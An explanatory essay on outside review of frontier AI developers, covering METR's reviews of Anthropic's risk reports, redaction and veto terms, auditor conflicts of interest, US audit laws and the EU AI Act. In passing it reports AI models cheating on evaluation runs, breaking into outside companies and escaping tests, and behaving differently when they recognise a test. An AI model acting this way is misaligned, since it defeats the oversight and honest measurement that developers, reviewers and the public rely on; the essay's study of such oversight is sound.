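METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed only one such interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is reassuring but limited evidence. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new model. As Anthropic revised its report, the number of significant issues in METR's review fell from six to three, and the number of minor ones fell from 17 to nine. METR still thought that Opus 4 could have bad goals without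 putting them into words, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

By February 2026, Anthropic was assessing a more capable model, and METR found more to dispute. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises two main objections. The first is that Anthropic's tests for unintended goals may not work if the model recognises them as tests. METR pointed to misbehaviour that those tests had missed. While measuring abilities, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which the earlier Opus 4.5 did, although it had not searched for cheating in the same way both times.

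The second objection is that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Private correspondence resolved others but sometimes gave METR new reasons for concern. Anthropic had automatically scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that people had made a basic check of those. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than reported. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

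### A survey of 16 employees

The next review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), focused mainly on the survey. The section covers the risk that an AI could do scientific research by itself, including research that produces even more capable AI. Anthropic asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed it could.

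METR saw the questions and found several problems. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the answer the company expected. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same with those who gave the lowest answer.

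Anthropic had counted one of the five among those who did not believe the model met the threshold, but its correspondence then showed that this employee had never directly said so. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that accounted for the correction METR expected.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. An assessment can therefore reach the right conclusion and still be inadequate. An authority that waits for a model to cause harm before it questions an assessment will miss inadequate assessments of this kind.

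### Deeper access in autumn 2026

METR's next study went much further. A team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It studied performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests.

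The same access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording may have been accurate, but people who read only that version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

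METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on this material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover incidents before the reviewer has read anything. After Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies during tests, staff began gathering transcripts to share with METR. They came across a set that their search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed, which contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as severe.

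METR's March review of Opus 4.6 was based partly on the absence of major incidents since the model's release. That was accurate, because the January intrusion happened during a test. But METR's list of the misbehaviour it knew about did not include the intrusion, which Anthropic did not identify until August. Even full access to what the company knew in March would not have revealed it.

Such access has been useful at OpenAI as well as Anthropic. METR reported in October 2026 that outsiders with deep access at OpenAI had found gaps.

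### What reviewers may publish

A reviewer with extensive access may still be unable to tell the public what it found. OpenAI reviews its assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and its contracts require written approval before publication. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's reviews altogether. A vetoed review would not be published, so readers cannot tell from published reviews how often companies use such a right. METR could say openly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto harder to hide.

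The same kind of veto still applied in October to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a relatively lightweight review based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR had negotiated the terms before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. Until they approved the use of that information, they could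 also leave the project without the public finding out.

METR openly described how this affected its work. It needs good relations with the companies, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a customer or regulator might want them. METR stands by its conclusions, and they may well be right. But where it didn't criticize a company, it may still have had criticisms that it left out.

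In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question".

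The November study gives some support to both sides. METR had much deeper access than in 2025, which gave it better grounds for its judgement but left the public relying more heavily on its word. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to keep it from helping competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In 2025, Anthropic had made only small redactions to its risk report, and METR judged them reasonable.

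Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish a redacted version of an audit and give the full version to their boards, their executives and, in some cases, a regulator. Someone other than the company and its auditor could then read the evidence.

### Objections and replies

Companies' most obvious concern is leaks, and reviewers are attractive targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model, but the key worked only for models already available to the public. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

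Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the company's offices, or having an AI summarise it. This is a good answer for documents, but a weaker one for a hacking model with its safeguards off, which can do damage during the review. All four of Anthropic's intrusions happened in tests that an outside partner had built. Keeping such tests on the developer's own computers would remove one source of error, but OpenAI's models escaped from a test that OpenAI was running.

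Delay matters in an industry where a few weeks can decide who leads. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports did not delay Opus 4.6, but they also could not have stopped a bad release, because the model had been in public use for weeks when the sabotage review appeared and for months when the research review did. METR also tests some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. One solution is to have outsiders test the model quickly before release and review the company more slowly on a regular schedule. METR designed its four-company project to be repeated on such a schedule. The slower review would still come too late for some models, which the developer would have to release based on its own assessment and a short outside test.

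Others doubt that the tests measure much. Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risk, because the technology changes so quickly. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' reasoning sometimes included signs that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

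Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling does not help people anticipate new problems, and that the field does not really know how to do that. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, a point METR had pressed in March.

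A bad test is just as bad when the developer runs it, so this objection counts against self-assessment too. A reviewer can at least stop a developer from concluding too much from weak evidence, as METR did with the survey. But an outsider who repeats a bad test and gets the same result could make everyone more confident in that result.

Reviewers also struggle to keep up with developers. Chiodo says that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Placing reviewers inside companies would help them learn faster, but Edwards calls that "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", since people find it hard to criticise colleagues they socialise with. Reviewers' independence also depends on who appoints and pays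 them.

Even a good review goes out of date. METR published its opinion of Anthropic's mid-July models in November. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

Anthropic's risk reports already list conditions of this kind, and reviewers can check whether the list is complete. In March 2026, METR noticed that the list no longer included one condition from the 2025 report: that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. If another developer began to do so, weaker safeguards there might give Claude more opportunity for sabotage, and part of Anthropic's argument would become much weaker even if the model had not changed.

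## Who chooses, pays and licenses the reviewer

Suppose Ostler, the invented chatbot company, needs an independent audit and asks two firms for quotes. The first wants ten weeks, the training logs and interviews with a dozen engineers, while the second wants two weeks and a copy of the company's policies. Ostler picks the second firm, which is cheaper. Nobody has done anything dishonest, but if that firm writes a harsh report, it can expect Ostler to try another firm next year.

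An auditor in that position can be lenient without lying. It can test fewer things, accept an explanation it might have questioned, or describe a serious failing as a suggestion for improvement. Readers of the report would probably not notice. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in each of the reviews described above. Anthropic may have been right each time, but nobody can establish that from the reviews alone.

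Reviewers can depend on developers for access to models as well as for fees. According to an article reproduced in the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. The model METR used came from the same family as the models that carried out the attack.

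### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when companies hire their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported the readings to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

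They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half in a treatment group. The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. For the treatment plants, the researchers changed four things over two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate set in advance.
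- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings, about one in five, at the same plants. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings, as judged by the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (the fine dust and soot in smoke), but back-checks showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors wrongly reported compliance in about 29% of readings under the old system and were about 80% less likely to do so under the new one.

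Pollution from plants in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate readings.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at the plants that had hired them, so a lack of skill cannot explain their false readings.

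Plants in the experiment's treatment group received all the changes together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. A government that adopted only one of these changes could not be sure of the same effect.

### What carries over to AI

An auditor that an AI developer picks and pays has the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat plants' auditors did, and the developer probably has more money at stake than a plant. Licensing alone may not keep AI auditors honest, since Gujarat's regulator had already licensed the auditors who sent it false readings.

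Back-checks could work for AI too. A second team could rerun a random sample of an auditor's tests, or read a sample of the same logs, without telling the auditor in advance which ones. This would be good at catching invented results, miscounted answers and checks that never took place.

It would be less good at catching poor judgement. An engineer testing a chimney's emissions measures a known quantity and compares it with a legal limit. Catastrophic risk from frontier AI has no agreed measure and no legal limit. Two competent reviewers could read Anthropic's survey of 16 employees and disagree in good faith about how much it proved.

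Random assignment would also have a bigger drawback for AI reviews than for the Gujarat audits. A Gujarat auditor could start measuring at an unfamiliar plant, whereas METR's later reviews of Anthropic drew on what it had learned in earlier ones. Assigning a new auditor every year would lose some of that knowledge. Assigning one for, say, three years would preserve more of it without letting the developer choose.

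Gujarat's pollution regulator could shut down a plant, whereas an AI developer with a bad audit in Illinois risks a lawsuit and a fine. More honest auditing might therefore change developers' behaviour less than it changed the plants' behaviour.

### The audit duty in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's Act requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The thresholds for computing power and revenue are the same as California's, and smaller frontier developers do not need an audit.

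The audit covers one section of the Act. That section includes the duties to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, to publish a report with each new model, to send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and to avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor would assess incidents mainly against what the developer's own framework promises.

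The developer's choice of auditor is subject to three conditions:

- **Competence.** The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in such people.
- **Financial interest.** Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, so Ostler could not hire a firm in which it has invested.
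- **Payment.** The developer may pay the auditor, but may not make the payment or its size depend on the result.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

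The auditor then writes a report, which must contain:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough power;
4. a list of the people who took part in the audit;
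5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
6. the method of the audit and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. It has separate rules on how long the developer must keep the unredacted report and how much of it the state may see.

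These rules prohibit the most blatant conflicts of interest, and the sixth item should help readers distinguish a ten-week audit from a two-week one. But the developer still selects and pays the auditor. Nobody approves the choice, and the Act does not limit how many years the same firm may serve. Promising to pay more for a favourable report would be illegal, but a developer that hires a different auditor after an unfavourable one would be much harder to challenge.

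Supporters of private audits argue partly that auditors will be careful in order to protect their reputations. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, from an advocacy group that offered input on the Illinois bill, compares AI auditors with the big accounting firms. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had approved the energy company Enron's accounts. That collapse gives other auditors a reason to be careful, but Andersen also had a reputation to lose, and the threat of losing it works only if somebody eventually discovers the truth.

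### Alternatives to the Illinois model

Several other American laws and proposals deal with the choice of reviewer, but reviewers have started work under few of them.

| Measure | Legal status on 8 December 2026 | Outside control over the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; voluntary; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The state designates reviewers that meet its criteria |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Auditors must register and follow rules on independence |
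| Virginia HB 797 | Law, but it only orders a study | Possibly a state licence later |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | Federal licence for reviewers of the biggest developers |
| Federal "Great American AI Act" | Discussion draft, not introduced | Licence |
| California ASSURE Act | Bill, introduced on 7 December 2026 | The state assigns evaluators to developers |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement with six companies | None announced |

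Only the ASSURE Act would clearly take the choice of reviewer away from the developer. The others mostly limit which reviewers a developer can choose, or set rules for those reviewers' conduct.

#### California's two laws

California's governor signed both laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. By 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending or removing one.

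According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free from the control of the company it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates if, as in Illinois, the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not require any developer to use an IVO.

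AB 1405 is less selective but applies more widely. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must list its certifications, describe its services in up to 500 words and explain the standards it uses (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The public register must state that registration is not an endorsement.

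The independence rules in AB 1405 are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed Ostler's risk controls could not audit them. A former employee of the company who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. The auditor must disclose the limits of the audit in its report, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. The same requirement would be useful in Illinois, where an auditor must describe what it reviewed but need not list what it could not see.

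An early version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so someone who audited Ostler could apply to work there as soon as the audit ended.

Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from many of the requirements, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year, based on the agency's estimate.

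BSA, a software industry group, told legislators in August that a state framework for IVOs was premature. A reasonable argument for that view is that even experts find it very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to, as the Center for Democracy and Technology observes. California could therefore end up giving official status to whatever methods are popular in 2027. But the law requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, and a developer that distrusts an IVO's methods doesn't have to hire it.

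Virginia is moving more slowly. The Transparency Coalition reports that HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how Virginia might license IVOs and to recommend legislation. If the study goes as planned, legislators should have a bill to consider in early 2027.

#### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have put forward two related texts. They released the broader one, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from a professional association for privacy specialists, the draft would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year by state-licensed IVOs. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development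 of AI models.

In July 2026, the two representatives introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, a third-party auditor would certify that a large developer follows its own framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed IVO would also assess whether the framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. An IVO could therefore criticise a company for having a weak framework even if the company follows it fully.

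The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) states that each very large developer must retain an IVO for continuing assessment. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a "large" developer is one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

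Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, likes the bill because it does not fix one testing method in law. Licensed verifiers would compete and improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, prefers uniform national standards to fifty different state laws. A developer would find one audit regime easier to manage than several.

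Competition among verifiers is the weak point, because a developer may choose the least demanding one, although verifiers might also compete to have the best methods. Revoking licences helps only if the government can tell which verifiers are too lenient, and it would probably need something like Gujarat's back-checks to find out. The bill would also remove an existing safeguard if it replaced state rules with weaker ones. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers, which could include the Illinois duty. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply through a designated federal law instead, but only if that law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own.

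#### Evaluators assigned by the state

The ASSURE Act (AB 1) would strengthen SB 53. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, which the bill defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act*, 2026). Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release.

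The bill has serious political support. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who strongly endorses the bill, notes in the detailed commentary *RTFB* that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and California's attorney general is a formal co-sponsor. Some OpenAI employees have also welcomed it. It is not yet law, and legislators had barely begun to consider it in early December.

State assignment addresses the problem that Illinois leaves open, because an evaluator who criticises Ostler doesn't need Ostler to hire them again. It doesn't remove the risk of "cultural capture" that Lilian Edwards saw in Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside companies. Moving evaluators between companies every few years would reduce that risk, but some expertise would be lost.

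#### The White House accord

The quickest of these arrangements has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. The original text had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes these deadlines.

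Under voluntary pledges, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

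The deadlines are in an odd order, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has adopted the standards the auditor will apply. The auditor could usefully spend that month criticising the draft standards, or it could just wait for the company to decide what it wants audited.

The accord's advantage is that, if the companies keep their word, all six will have an outside auditor a full year before the Illinois duty begins. But a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm for a short review, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from a serious review until the auditor published something.

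### Should an audit protect a company in court?

The sharpest dispute over AI audits arose over SB 813, which began as a very different bill. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the original version let developers choose whether to meet safety standards written by independent panels, and those that earned a certificate would receive legal protection.

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, explains that a certificate would have been an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage. With an affirmative defence, a defendant can escape liability even if everything the injured person alleges is true. The defence would have excluded only intentional misconduct, so it would have protected a careless company with a certificate from such claims.

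Companies with the weakest safeguards have the most to fear from an audit, so they have little reason to volunteer for one. Legal protection gives them a reason to take part. A group of academics and other experts who backed the bill argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could write strong standards while remaining accountable to government. A developer would also know in advance what it had to do, instead of learning from a jury years later that its precautions were inadequate.

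The committee's analysis gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not have held either the company or the developer liable under the original bill. Another concern in the analysis was that a company which bought certified software would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them could make its conduct look intentional.

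It predicted a "race to the bottom" among the certifiers too, because they would compete for customers and could attract them with lower standards. The evidence from Gujarat makes this worry more credible. A clean audit is worth more to a company if it also prevents lawsuits, so a shield would increase the demand for lenient auditors.

Probably the best argument against the shield comes from the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people. If the certifiers' standards are good, a careful company doesn't need the shield, because it can already tell a court that it met them, and the court can take that as a sign of reasonable care. If the standards are poor, an injured person should not lose the right to sue because of them.

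Fathom, the bill's sponsor, had an interest of its own. It told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organisations that could qualify as certifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, co-wrote the Fortune article quoted earlier. Business groups also opposed the bill, though they might have been expected to welcome the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that industry would have too small a role, and the Chamber also objected to vague terms such as "heightened care".

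McNerney first agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken due care unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed the presumption too. Under the final law, an audit performed to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had asked for, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer, which may turn out to be the main problem with a voluntary law.

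IAPP reports that the Great American AI Act draft included a liability shield for IVOs. A small non-profit could not pay the damages from a billion-dollar disaster, so without some protection the most qualified reviewers might refuse the work. But complete protection would remove one of the few penalties for carelessness. A cap on damages, with no protection for reviewers who knowingly approve false claims, seems better than full immunity.

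Insurance could help with both problems. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers cannot easily cover frontier AI risks today because they have no trusted outside assessment to base a price on. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would want an accurate audit, so it might be a better client for the auditor than the developer is.

### Are there enough auditors?

All of these plans depend on having someone who can do the work. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) criticizes the Illinois Act for requiring an audit while describing a profession that does not exist. The Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but accountants developed theirs over many decades, and nothing comparable exists yet for frontier AI.

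Freedman and Hadfield dispute the shortage, arguing that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the major audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise. In their view, the field lacks a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. They expect a guaranteed market to attract engineers and researchers, most of whom now work for the developers.

By a rough estimate, fewer than 20 people could audit all six companies in the White House accord in a year. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Studies of that size at all six companies would take 165 person-weeks, or a little over three people for a year. METR examined a fairly narrow question, so full audits might need five times as many people.

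Finding those 20 would still be difficult. They need to understand frontier models well enough to challenge the people who build them, and be willing to forgo the salaries those people earn. They also need to have no ties to the company they examine, and many experts in the field have worked for a developer. Accountants could do some of the reviewing, because they know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures, which is most of what Illinois requires. They would need much more help to judge whether a model could assist with a biological weapon.

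The shortage also affects independence. If only four organisations can audit a frontier developer and only six developers need auditing, losing one client is a serious loss for an auditor. Random assignment would do less than it did in Gujarat, because a developer would soon know every possible auditor. Central payment and back-checks need fewer auditors than random assignment does. Even with only two organisations, a state could pay one to repeat a fifth of the other's tests, although they might become lenient if they regularly checked each other's work.

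## Deciding which systems need an outside assessment

Few people can audit advanced AI, so lawmakers have to decide which systems most need an audit. Under the EU AI Act, this depends mainly on what a system is for. Illinois looks at how much computing power went into a model and how much money its developer makes.

### How the EU divides high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk under the EU Act because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product-safety law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the purposes in Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current list, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

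Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the official standards and prefers internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas of Annex III | The provider, by internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

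The standards in the first row are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirement it covers. The Commission can also issue "common specifications" as a substitute. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a provider of a biometric system to use a notified body if neither exists, or if the provider has applied only part of the standard.

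For now, that makes outside assessment the normal route for biometrics. An October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. The others are still in development. Once they are complete, a company selling software that reads emotions from faces could assess it alone. A good standard makes self-assessment easier to do well, because the company has something definite to check against, but the company still has an interest in passing.

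Ostler's software for ranking job applicants falls in the employment area, so Ostler assesses it without an outsider whether or not any standards exist. Article 43 lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas, including employment, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### What changed for products in 2026

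The European Union's July 2026 amendments mostly reduced the number of products whose AI counts as high-risk. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, lift software that shortens waiting times would normally not count as a safety component, but software that stops the doors closing on people would. An outside assessment required only for reasons other than health or safety, such as radio interference, no longer makes a product's AI high-risk. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

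Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Manufacturers worried about whether they would keep this option if they added high-risk AI to the product. The amendments confirm that they do, but only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The option is of little use until such standards or specifications exist.

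By contrast, the assessment of a product with high-risk AI must now cover the company's quality management system as well as the AI itself. Notified bodies that already work under product law may assess the AI if they meet certain conditions, including independence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The new dates come with a grace period. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. Ostler could release its hiring software in November 2027 and sell that version for years without a conformity assessment. Most software needs frequent changes, so the exemption may not last long. But it gives companies a reason to rush out a product they might otherwise have tested for another few months. Providers of systems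 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### What a notified body does

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, which the provider would otherwise check alone. It can inspect the provider's training and testing data and ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it runs its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the model. It issues a certificate only if the system passes. VDE, a German standards and testing organisation, expects a forthcoming European standard to specify the kinds of evidence that notified bodies should collect for each requirement.

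These are strong powers by the standards of AI auditing. METR had to negotiate its access at Anthropic and could not have stopped a release. A provider that refuses a notified body's reasonable requests may be denied a certificate, and without one it cannot lawfully sell the system.

The provider normally chooses its notified body, which brings back the problem of the lenient auditor. The 2026 amendments create an exception. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and assigns it to a notified body acting on its behalf. The provider still pays the notified body, but the Commission can take the work away from one that does it badly. At present this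 would mainly affect biometric systems, and therefore few companies. Still, it has a public authority choose the assessor, which most of the American measures do not.

### How a provider can rule itself out

A provider can avoid conformity assessment entirely by concluding that its Annex III system is not high-risk. Article 6 allows this if the system does not pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions, and meets at least one of four conditions:

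- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate somebody automatically, for example to predict how well an applicant would do a job.

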